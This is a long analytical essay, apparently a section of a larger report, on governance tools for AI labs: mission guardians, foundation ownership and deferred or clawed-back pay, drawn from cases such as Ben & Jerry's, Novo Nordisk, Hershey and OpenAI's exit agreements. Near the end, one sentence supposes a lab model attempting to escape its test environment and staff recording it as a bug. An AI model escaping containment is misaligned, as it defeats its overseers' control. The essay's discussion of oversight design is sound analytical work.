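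The two sides disagreed even about the announcement. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a line promising that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC this was not their position. They had authority over the social mission, but the staff who ran the website worked for the chief executive.

American politicians condemned the decision, and at least half a dozen states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors could block the chief executive from licensing the trademark, but Unilever made this transfer itself.

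The directors sued in July 2022, and a judge refused to halt the transfer while the case went on. They settled in December, before any court had decided whether the transfer broke the 2000 agreement. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In a later amendment, it also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever then rejected the first two groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator ruled that the refusal was reasonable.

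### How the directors lost their seats

The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and, later, about President Trump. Unilever denied censoring them. In 2025, after a dispute over an audit, Unilever stopped funding Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. It also spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became Ben & Jerry's new owner.

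The 2000 agreement barred the owner from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. Magnum instead changed the rules on who could serve, imposing a retroactive nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required the rest to sign its code of conduct, and they resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight board members had gone by January 2026, and that the two who remained had links to the parent company.

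On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither they nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf. He wrote that the board's powers were "outlined exhaustively" (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*), and they did not include suing for Ben & Jerry's. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed settlement payments (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*).

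Days later the company named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026) in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that the appointments were improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. The old foundation will suspend operations on December 31 unless it wins a favourable ruling, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026).

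In September Magnum countersued Mittal, alleging that she had mistreated colleagues and channelled about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that her lawyers called this a campaign of intimidation. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation.

The 2000 agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order to stop breaches, but the company's chief executive answers to the owner that might breach it. Under a similar veto, a mission guardian needs the right to sue in its own name and legal funding that the owner can't cut off.

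### Can a guardian do too much?

The familiar worry is that mission guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also impose large costs on investors by acting on a mistaken idea of how to serve the mission. A goal like benefiting society is too open-ended for a company to reward guardians for achieving it, and investors cannot dismiss guardians who get it wrong.

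Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for guardians who harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. They argue that the directors of Ben & Jerry's cost Unilever billions of dollars and turned a licensee with an expiring contract into a permanent owner. Their other example is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. They consider Anthropic less exposed because a supermajority of its shareholders can end its trust's powers, but they concede that this makes the trust more likely to do too little.

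They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI labs would make the public much safer, since labs without guardians would rush to take any profitable opportunity that a cautious lab gave up. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers. He does not say which side hired him.

The argument relies on very few companies. Fried and Reiter count three with guardians of this kind, and only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove. If half of all such arrangements eventually broke down, there would be a one-in-four chance that the first two both did. Fried and Reiter also count only companies whose missions conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start, and these are the most likely to end up in a public fight. That criterion excludes the Hershey Company and Novo Nordisk.

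The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's also lasted 21 years before it broke down. If the directors' account is right, they kept a factory open and protected the quality of the product in that time, at no obvious great cost to Unilever. Twenty-one good years from an AI lab's guardians would cover a period in which the technology may change beyond recognition. But a single bad decision at a lab could do far more harm than an ice cream boycott, so a good average record would be less reassuring for a lab.

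The harm to Unilever had several causes. Fried and Reiter write that its shares lost almost $10 billion over a very short period in July 2021, and acknowledge that it published disappointing results at around the same time. According to one of the news reports they cite, rising commodity prices caused a 6% fall. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so that fall was about $9 billion and could account for nearly all of the loss.

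Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But by January 2022 investors were also unhappy about Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for the consumer-health business of the drugmaker GSK. The states' pension funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings, less than 1% of Unilever's value, and in Berk and van Binsbergen's model of boycotts, sales on that scale barely move a share price. Unilever certainly paid legal fees, and its managers spent a great deal of time on the dispute, but nobody has shown that it cost the company billions.

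The second half of "double trouble" is better supported, because sales in the settlements did continue. But the directors failed largely because Unilever had kept enough power to bypass them. It appointed the chief executive, controlled the money and could transfer the Israeli business itself. With a clear veto over that transfer, the directors might have ended the sales, at a higher cost to Unilever. The case is therefore weak evidence that guardians defeat their own purpose when they have enough power to carry out their decisions. It better supports the view that a guardian should find out how the owner can respond before starting a public fight.

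### Vetoes over a sale or a change of purpose

In a steward-owned company, the people who run the business hold nearly all the votes but cannot sell the company for their own gain. An outside foundation holds a small voting stake, often 1%, and can veto any attempt to undo these rules, but it has no say in how the company is run.

Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees and other climate projects, adopted this structure in 2018. Its founder, Christian Kroll, and his co-owner, Tim Schumacher, gave up the right to sell their shares at a profit or take profits out of the company, and the shares have to stay with people who work on Ecosia. German law normally lets the holders of three-quarters of the votes rewrite a company's articles, so the two men could have reversed these restrictions. To prevent that, they gave a veto share to the Purpose Foundation, a charity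 that promotes steward ownership.

There is no well-known case of the foundation using its veto at Ecosia. Kroll and Schumacher chose the limits themselves, so they had little reason to challenge them. A real test would come if their successors received a very large offer for the company. Ecosia also has no outside shareholders who would lose profits if the veto blocked a sale. A lab that had raised billions of dollars would find the same terms much harder to adopt.

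The news agency Reuters, though not steward-owned, shows what can happen to a narrow veto when a company receives a large offer. When Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it gave one founders share to a company run by trustees, who were to protect the agency's independence and freedom from bias. Nobody else could hold 15% or more of Reuters, and the trustees could outvote all the other shareholders to stop a takeover. In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson offered about £8.7 billion for Reuters, in a deal that would give the Thomson family's holding company about 53% of the combined business.

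The trustees could have blocked the sale, but they waived the limit in return for concessions. Thomson extended Reuters' principles of independence to the whole merged company, and the trustees kept their founders share. Whether they got enough is debatable, since Reuters had been protected from any dominant owner and now has one. The case also makes Fried and Reiter's count of three companies look narrow, because the Reuters trustees could override investors who wanted to sell. Fried and Reiter could reply that a reputation for independence helps a news agency make money, so its mission seldom conflicts with its investors' interests.

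### Broad and narrow mandates compared

A veto over a sale is easy to operate because sales are rare and investors know about the restriction when they buy their shares. A foundation with a few part-time trustees can manage it. But like owner D's veto in the imaginary lab, it has no effect on a risky release.

A broad mandate like the one at Ben & Jerry's can cover everyday decisions, which makes it much harder to exercise. The guardians need to know what managers are planning, and they depend on them to carry out their wishes. They also have to judge what the mission requires in cases nobody foresaw, and in 2021 the directors and Unilever could not agree on what it required.

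The two powers work better together. The directors of Ben & Jerry's lost the dispute over Israel when Unilever transferred the rights, and lost their seats when Magnum rewrote the board's rules. A narrow veto could have covered both of these changes to the company's structure. If the 2000 agreement had clearly required the directors' consent to each change, and let them enforce this in court, the owner would have had to keep bargaining with them. But Unilever might have refused to buy the company on those terms.

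## What do foundation-owned companies such as Novo Nordisk show?

The directors of Ben & Jerry's could object to what Unilever did, but they owned none of the company. In Europe, some charitable foundations hold the controlling shares in large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the watchmaker Rolex and the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Such a foundation has no owners, and its board usually picks its own successors.

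Novo Nordisk is an especially useful comparison for an AI lab because it has public investors as well as a foundation owner. The foundation forced out most of the company's board in 2025, though for commercial reasons.

### How the foundation keeps control

Novo Nordisk has A shares and B shares, and each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares and some B shares through its investment company, Novo Holdings. The public can buy only B shares, which have traded in Copenhagen since 1974, according to the business-school case *Novo Nordisk 09* (2023). Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* gives the foundation's holdings as of November 2024, and the last row of the table is calculated from them.

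| Holding | Part of the capital | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's A shares | 24.07% | 76.02% |
| Foundation's B shares | 3.98% | 1.26% |
| All other B shares | 71.95% | 22.72% |

The foundation's total holding had barely changed a year later, at 28.1% of the capital and 77.3% of the votes, according to Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025*. Because each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share, the company could more than triple the number of B shares before the A shares lost their majority of the votes.

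Shareholders elect eight of the twelve current directors by simple majority, so the foundation can choose all eight. Employees elect the other four. Changing the company's articles requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. The foundation can block such a change, but would normally need other shareholders' votes to pass one.

Unlike a founder with extra votes, the foundation has to keep its A shares. Under the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association*, it can give up control only in a transaction such as a merger or an issue of new shares, and only if its board thinks this is necessary to keep the business competitive. The Danish authorities and two-thirds of the board must agree. Apart from any employee representatives, board members elect one another for one-year terms.

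The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four purposes. It must provide a stable basis for the business and research of Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis. It also supports medical research, diabetes research in Danish hospitals, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. None of these purposes requires it to put patients' safety ahead of profit.

Danish law makes the arrangement hard to undo, because a founder who gives a company to a foundation cannot take it back. The Danish Business Authority supervises these foundations and has sometimes made them give away more money. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) describes a foundation that gave its beneficiaries nothing despite years of good returns. The foundation said its businesses needed the money to survive fierce competition, but the regulator ordered it to pay out. Another foundation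 owned a company that distributed only 6% of its surplus, and the regulator told the foundation to use its power as a shareholder to get more.

A regulator would find it much harder to judge whether a foundation had done enough to make an AI lab safe than to check a charity's payments against its accounts.

### The 2025 boardroom dispute

Until 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation had a policy of limiting its own role on the board. *Ownership*, a policy page dated October 2024, says that the foundation supports a chair who is independent of it, wants most directors to be independent, and nominates only two directors itself.

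The company then ran into trouble in the weight-loss market, where its American competitor Eli Lilly was winning customers and some US pharmacies were selling cheaper copies of Novo's drugs. In May 2025 the board announced that the chief executive would leave, and by October the share price had fallen 36% since the start of the year. According to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma’s Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership*, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, thought the directors had been too slow to see how the American market was changing.

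The board offered to add a few directors with new skills and keep most of the existing ones, but the foundation wanted a bigger, faster change. On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides could not agree and that seven directors, including the chair, Helge Lund, would not stand for election at a special shareholder meeting. Lund said the board had taken into account the foundation's "control of the majority of votes". The old directors stepped aside without a contested election because they knew they would lose.

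The meeting took place on November 14, 24 days after the announcement. Shareholders elected Sørensen, Novo's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, as the company's chair, along with three other new directors. He also remained chair of the foundation.

This was a sharp break with the foundation's policy. Novo Nordisk acknowledged that only two of its five shareholder-elected directors were now independent. An analyst called the change "a bit of a coup", a word Sørensen rejected. He told investors that the foundation did not want to run the company this way for long, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said he would serve for two to three years and find a successor. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against the new directors, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder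 Vote*, but opponents had no chance of winning.

Three more independent directors joined in March 2026, restoring an independent majority among the eight. The company's sales have not yet recovered. In February, Novo Nordisk (2026) forecast that adjusted sales would fall by 5% to 13% in 2026, before currency effects, because of lower prices and competition. The new board had been in place for less than three months by then, so the forecast is poor evidence about its work.

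Unlike the guardians of Ben & Jerry's, the foundation acted quickly and got the board it wanted. But both sides spoke publicly about growth, competition and the pace of change, and neither suggested that the old board had neglected patients. The foundation also had a strong financial reason to act. In 2025 Novo Holdings received 15.4 billion kroner from the companies it controls, almost three-quarters of its total income, and the foundation awarded 11.8 billion kroner in grants.

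### How well do foundation-owned companies do?

The evidence on foundation-owned companies doesn't show that they perform badly. Most of it comes from Denmark, which has more than a thousand foundations that own companies. Economists might expect poor performance because the foundation's board members don't get richer when the company does well, and nobody can buy the company in order to replace them.

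*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, 2004) compared companies listed in Copenhagen and found no sign that foundation-owned ones did worse than the rest. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and three colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace managers less often and survive longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often claim that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, against about 10% of others.

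Founders' choices could explain much of that difference. People rarely set up a foundation to own a failing company. Suppose that 1,000 companies start up, 150 survive 25 years, and 100 survive 40. If founders create foundations only once their companies are 25 years old, about 67% of the foundation-owned companies will reach 40, compared with 10% of all 1,000 companies, even if the foundations do nothing for them. Researchers can compare companies of similar age, size and industry, but they can't easily measure how good a company's prospects looked when its founder gave it away.

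Foundations can also sell a struggling company, which removes it from the group of foundation-owned companies. In the 1980s and 1990s the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, found it hard to meet its drug company's need for investment while funding research. It sold its remaining shares to the drugmaker Glaxo in 1995 and spread the money across many investments.

Some foundations take large risks with their companies' products, even though the companies' low debt suggests financial caution. Novo's foundation refused several proposed mergers in the 1990s and 2000s because it would have lost control. During that time, the company kept working on the type of drug that became Wegovy, even though competitors had dropped similar projects over severe side effects. Eldar and Ørberg attribute this persistence to the foundation's medical expertise and its interest in long-term income. The drug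 succeeded, but its failure could have ruined the company. A lab with a patient owner might likewise spend years on safety research, or on a dangerous capability that its competitors had abandoned.

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than a hundred Danish companies to see which foundations make good owners. They measured "managerial distance", which is how separate a foundation is from its company. The distance is greater, for instance, when the two share few board members. Companies with more distance performed better, perhaps because the foundation's board could judge the managers more objectively.

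Causation could also run the other way. Novo's foundation put its own chair in charge of the company after the share price fell, so in that case poor performance brought the foundation closer to the company. A foundation that wants to prevent dangerous releases may also need to stay closer than one that wants dividends, because a lab's annual accounts won't reveal an alarming test result.

### Hershey's abandoned sale

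The American chocolate maker Hershey shows what it can cost to keep a company under a charity's control. Its founder, Milton Hershey, left his shares to a trust that funds a school for poor children. According to Fried and Reiter, the trust now holds roughly 80% of the votes. In July 2002 the trustees, who had most of the school's money in Hershey, announced that they wanted to sell the company. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30.

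People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervised the state's charities and was running for governor, persuaded a court to halt the sale. The trustees abandoned it in September, and the share price fell to $65.

The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated the cost in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). After adjusting for movements in the wider market, they found that Hershey's shares rose more than 25% on the news of the sale and fell nearly 12% when the trustees cancelled it. They concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, of which about $850 million belonged to the trust, and so to the school.

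Klick and Sitkoff treat the loss as a sign that the trust was a poor owner, but a competitor might have paid extra for Hershey to close factories or face less competition, however well the trust had run it. The estimate also leaves out what the town would have lost in a sale. Still, it is a reasonable measure of what investors give up when they can't sell to the highest bidder, and investors in a lab that a foundation refused to sell could lose far more.

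The attorney general's role also poses a risk for safety-minded owners, because a public official who can make a charity keep its promises can also push it to favour local jobs or the official's own election campaign.

### Separating the money from the votes

The Novo Nordisk Foundation both controls the company and lives off its profits. Two well-known private companies give these roles to different bodies.

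| Company | Body with most of the votes | Body with most of the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, about 93% | Robert Bosch Stiftung, about 94% |
| Patagonia | Patagonia Purpose Trust, 100% | Holdfast Collective, 98% |

Bosch is a German maker of car parts and household appliances. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, owns nearly all of Bosch's capital but has no votes, and it spends its dividends on health, education and other causes. The votes belong to a separate trust, which owns almost no capital and whose members include current and former Bosch executives and outside businesspeople. When Bosch announced about 13,000 job cuts in September 2025, the foundation could not vote against them.

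Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave away all their shares in the company in 2022. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received the voting shares, 2% of the total, and must keep the company true to its environmental aims. Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit, received the non-voting shares and spends the dividends on environmental causes. According to Eldar and Ørberg, the family divided the shares this way for tax reasons. Because Holdfast does not manage Patagonia, its income from the company counts as passive and is free of income tax.

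In both companies, the body that receives the money does not control the business. Holdfast is in much the same position as owner A in the imaginary lab, who has a large claim on the profits and no vote. Holdfast can fund campaigns against pollution, but the trust decides how Patagonia makes its jackets.

Separating voting rights from economic rights could help at an AI lab. A foundation that depends on a lab's dividends loses income whenever the lab delays a release, so it may become as impatient as other investors. A trust without economic rights has no financial reason to hurry, but it also loses no money if it runs the company badly. Somebody still has to choose its trustees. At Bosch, many of the people who hold the votes have spent their careers in the company, and a similar group at a lab might be slow to overrule old colleagues.

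Like Ecosia, Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors pressing for higher profits. The Bosch family owns most of the Bosch shares that the foundation does not, and Patagonia has no other shareholders.

### Held for income or for a social aim

Eldar and Ørberg argue that people often confuse two kinds of company under nonprofit control. In the first, which includes Novo Nordisk, Rolex and Hershey, a charity owns the company for income to fund good works elsewhere. In the second, a nonprofit controls the company so that the business itself does good, even when that costs money. Greyston Bakery in New York, for example, hires people without interviews or background checks, and a foundation owns it to preserve that practice. Patagonia combines the two, since the Holdfast Collective receives its income and a trust protects its purpose.

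The managers of an income-generating company may keep reinvesting its profits, so that little reaches the charity. A socially oriented company may instead quietly drop its social aim because it is expensive to pursue. Eldar and Ørberg think outside investors make this much more likely, especially if the company depends on them for money or staff. They count OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring as socially oriented, and think the restructuring moved it towards the income-generating kind.

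Hwang and Lund (2025) argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that a sense of purpose explains why nonprofit-controlled businesses succeed in so many industries. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that employees work harder for a purpose they believe in, and that performance pay and shareholder control may weaken this effect. If they are right, a lab with a credible safety mission might find it easier to hire good researchers, which would partly offset the profits it gave up.

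Eldar and Ørberg reply that companies like Novo Nordisk pursue profit much as their competitors do. The 2025 dispute supports their claim, since the foundation stepped in to restore growth. A purpose might still motivate Novo's scientists, but it doesn't seem to have changed what the foundation wanted from the board.

### How much can an AI lab learn from Novo Nordisk?

Fried and Reiter argue that the examples of Novo Nordisk and Hershey should not reassure investors in OpenAI. The Hershey trustees have to fund a school and Novo's foundation has to fund research, so both want a profitable company, as other shareholders do. A guardian whose mission is to make AI benefit humanity, such as the OpenAI Foundation, may have to give up profits. Fried and Reiter think any conflict at Novo will probably be fairly minor, while conflict at OpenAI is inevitable and could be severe.

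Charitable foundations that own companies for income have seldom stopped them from selling harmful products. The Carlsberg Foundation funds scientific research with profits from beer, and a charitable foundation is the largest owner of the cigar maker Scandinavian Tobacco Group. If a foundation that funded hospitals owned an AI lab, it might do a great deal of good with the dividends and never question a model release.

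Charities and other shareholders can still disagree about whether to sell a company. Novo's foundation turned down mergers that some investors might have welcomed, and Hershey's abandoned sale cost the other shareholders almost $2 billion, according to Klick and Sitkoff. Even so, investors have kept buying shares in both companies.

The best reply to Fried and Reiter is that a safety-minded owner can learn from how Novo's foundation holds power, even if the foundation uses that power for profit. For half a century, investors have bought shares in the company even though they cannot remove or buy out its controlling owner. The foundation has kept control through merger proposals and a collapse in the share price, and it replaced a board in less than a month. Its A shares would carry the same votes if its articles required it to put safety first.

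The reply makes a convincing case that a foundation can keep control and use it, but a weaker case that investors would pay for the shares. Novo's investors may accept their small vote because they expect the foundation to want profits. Investors might pay much less for shares in a lab whose foundation had promised to halt profitable releases.

A few closer parallels exist, but they are small. Better Society Capital, a British company that invests in charities and social enterprises, has several large banks among its shareholders. A nonprofit called the Oversight Trust holds 80% of the votes, and no bank can have more than 5%. But the banks invested under a 2011 agreement with the government, so they weren't ordinary investors looking for the best return.

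## Can payouts that vest over time reward caution?

The Novo Nordisk Foundation could replace directors it thought too slow. An owner without that power might instead try to change what a lab's executives and staff earn from a risky decision. Much of their wealth is in company stock, which the company can delay, make conditional or take back. These terms can discourage risks that are likely to cause trouble within a few years, but they do little about rare disasters.

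### How the conditions work

Large technology companies mostly pay their staff in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later, on dates set by a vesting schedule. Under a common schedule, staff receive a quarter of the award after a year and the rest in instalments over the next three years.

Deferral holds back pay that a person has already earned, such as a bonus for 2026 that arrives in 2031. Forfeiture cancels a payout before it arrives, and a clawback recovers it afterwards. Clawbacks are harder to carry out because the recipient may have spent the money and the company may have to sue.

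The board's compensation committee usually decides whether someone has met a vesting condition. This is simple if the condition is that the person still works at the company. But if the condition is that no serious safety failure occurs, directors who approved a release may have to judge whether their own decision caused one.

Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover some executive pay after correcting serious errors in their accounts. But an AI accident would not trigger this rule, which covers only pay that depends on financial results and so excludes stock that vests with time.

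### A release that adds 10% to the share price

Suppose an executive at the imaginary lab holds $100 million of stock. Releasing a model before the safety team has finished its tests would raise the stock's value by 10%, but would carry a 2% chance of a serious accident within five years. Waiting would avoid the accident but give up the gain, because a competitor would release its model first.

If the stock vests at once, the executive can release the model and sell for $110 million before anything goes wrong. If the stock vests after five years and the executive loses it all after an accident, releasing early is worth 98% of $110 million on average, or $107.8 million. That is still $7.8 million more than waiting, because releasing early adds $10 million to the payout and the risk of forfeiture takes away only $2.2 million on average.

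For a gain of g and an accident probability of p, the executive does better by releasing early whenever:

**(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1**

With a 10% gain, forfeiture deters the executive only if the chance of an accident is above 9.1%. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the holding, so awarding more stock on the same terms would not help. To make a 2% risk unattractive, the lab would have to take another $390 million from the executive after an accident, which few people could pay.

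The table adds two other arrangements. In one, an auditor has a 10% chance of discovering that the lab skipped its tests, in which case the executive loses the stock even if no accident happens. In the other, the executive is owed a fixed $100 million instead of stock.

| Terms | Expected pay from waiting | Expected pay from releasing early |
|---|---|---|
| Stock vests at once | $100 million | $110 million |
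| Stock vests after five years, lost after an accident | $100 million | $107.8 million |
| The same, but also lost if an audit finds skipped tests | $100 million | $97.0 million |
| Fixed sum after five years, lost after an accident | $100 million | $98 million |

The audit works because skipping tests is more likely to be caught than to cause an accident. Even a weak audit leads to forfeited stock far more often than a 2% risk of an accident would.

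The threat of losing unvested stock after an accident cannot deter executives from risking a catastrophe so bad that money no longer matters. An executive who had sold everything for $110 million would lose as much as one whose stock had not vested. Executives may still be careful because they want to live, but that motive doesn't depend on their contracts. Pay can affect this kind of risk only by rewarding precautions or punishing skipped tests before a catastrophe happens.

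### What happened when banks delayed bonuses

Much of the evidence on deferral comes from banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bankers could collect bonuses for years on loans that later failed. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann studied Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, which both collapsed in 2008. They calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Lehman took out about $1 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion.

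Those executives also lost fortunes on shares they still held, so owning stock had not made them careful enough. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz compared almost a hundred banks and found that those whose chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests did no better in the crisis, with some evidence that they did worse. Shareholders may have wanted those risks too, so stock alone may not make a lab's leaders cautious.

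Regulators responded with longer waits. Since 2015, British regulators have required banks to be able to claw back senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years. They also made top managers wait as long as seven years for part of their bonuses, but cut that to four in 2025, partly to help banks compete for staff.

The effect of these rules is hard to measure because banks also had to hold more capital and face stricter supervision. Harris and colleagues (2018) avoided that problem with a laboratory experiment, reported in the Bank of England paper *How Do Bonus Cap and Clawback Affect Risk and Effort Choice?*. Volunteers made investment choices under different bonus schemes, and took less risk when they could lose their bonus after a bad result. The effect weakened when they had to reach a high target to earn any bonus. Vesting payouts may likewise do less to discourage risk at an AI lab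 whose staff think they must beat a competitor to earn anything.

Very long delays can backfire. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp modelled a bank that can rewrite its managers' contracts when regulators impose a delay on pay. Moderate delays can make managers more careful, especially if they have good job offers elsewhere. But managers value distant pay less, so a long delay makes it expensive to reward careful work, and the bank accepts less careful work as a result.

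Companies sometimes take money back. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board cancelled or recovered about $69 million of its former chief executive's pay, most of it stock that had not yet vested. The board first acted in September 2016, almost three years after the Los Angeles Times reported on the sales pressure behind the scandal.

Clawbacks can also lead managers to replace one kind of bad behaviour with another. Chan and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that had voluntarily adopted policies to recover pay after accounting errors. Managers manipulated their accounts less, but they more often met profit targets through business decisions such as cutting research. A lab that took back pay only after cyberattacks might become careless about other dangers.

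### Pay that behaves like debt

The fixed sum in the example made the executive cautious because it offered no part of the gain. Economists call such fixed claims inside debt. A company pension is the usual case. An executive may lose much of it if the company goes bankrupt but gets nothing extra if the share price doubles.

Chenyang Wei and David Yermack tested whether investors believe that inside debt makes companies safer. In early 2007, American companies had to disclose their executives' pensions and deferred pay in detail for the first time. In *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives* (2011), they report that when a company disclosed that its chief executive had a lot of inside debt, its bonds rose and its shares fell. Investors apparently expected less risk, which helped lenders and hurt shareholders. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal later found that banks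 whose chief executives held more inside debt in 2006 had a lower risk of default during the crisis. Cautious banks may have offered better pensions, so this finding is weaker evidence that the pensions caused the caution.

Credit Suisse's bonuses show the limits of this kind of pay. The bank paid some of its staff's bonuses in claims modelled on its riskiest bonds, which would become worthless if the bank got into serious trouble. They became worthless in March 2023, when the Swiss government arranged the bank's rescue. The claims were only part of the staff's pay, and no single employee could have saved the bank. In the imaginary lab, waiting would pay the executive more than releasing only if at least about 80% of the $100 million were a fixed claim.

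OpenAI once tried a related idea, capping what investors and staff could earn. Weiss doubts that caps encourage safety. Cloud companies often invest to get early access to a lab's technology or to do business with it, and a cap on their shares doesn't limit those benefits. Spending on safety often means giving up value now for larger gains later, and owners with capped returns have less reason to do that. A cap also has no effect until an investor gets near it. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so they could gain from risky releases for a long time.

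### Safety bonuses and missing accident reports

Companies in dangerous industries have paid safety bonuses for decades. The obvious measure is the number of reported injuries, which workers can reduce by having fewer accidents or by leaving injuries unreported.

Glenn Pransky and colleagues surveyed about a hundred workers doing similar industrial jobs for a 1999 study of under-reporting. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but more than 85% had symptoms they attributed to work, and 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties. Workers feared reprisals or thought pain was a normal part of the job. Managers admitted that their goal of zero reported injuries had created obstacles to reporting. The survey cannot separate the effect of rewards from that of fear, but it shows that official counts can miss most of the injuries and symptoms workers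 experience.

Injury counts also miss the risk of a rare disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that cost control had counted for 50% of the refinery's bonus formula and safety for 10%. The formula measured safety by the rate of injuries, such as falls and cuts, which is a poor predictor of explosions. In 2010, 11 workers died on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Transocean still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year, which it called "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". After public anger, the executives gave the money to the victims' families.

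A more successful scheme, described by Fox, Hopkins and Anger (1987), ran at two American open-pit mines from the 1970s. Miners earned stamps, which they could exchange for goods, when they and their work group avoided injuries. They also earned stamps for useful safety suggestions and lost them for failing to report an accident. Days lost to injury fell sharply and stayed low for years. The mines started the scheme at different times and each improved after starting it, which makes coincidence less likely.

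An AI lab could copy the miners' scheme by paying staff to report near misses and punishing concealment. Bonuses for having few incidents would instead give staff a reason to record a model's attempt to escape its test environment as a software bug.

### OpenAI's exit terms

OpenAI used its staff's stock in a way that discouraged warnings. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose stock that had already vested, which for many was most of what they had earned.

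Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign because he wanted to be free to criticise the company. He said the stock he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested stock, that he was embarrassed by the clause and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to cancel the stock. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested stock, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also released most former employees from the promise not to criticise the company.

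The threat could work even though OpenAI never carried it out. OpenAI was unlisted, so former staff could usually sell their shares only in sales the company organised. Vox reported that OpenAI could also exclude them from those sales.

Any long deferral carries some of the same danger. A safety researcher with $20 million vesting over the next five years would lose it by resigning in protest. A lab that wanted deferral to encourage caution could let staff keep their unvested stock if they left after raising a serious concern that an outside reviewer found reasonable.

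### Does stock make staff less cautious?

*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined stake of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or almost $44 million each on average. But at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). If a release raised the share price by 10%, the average employee would be about $4.4 million richer.

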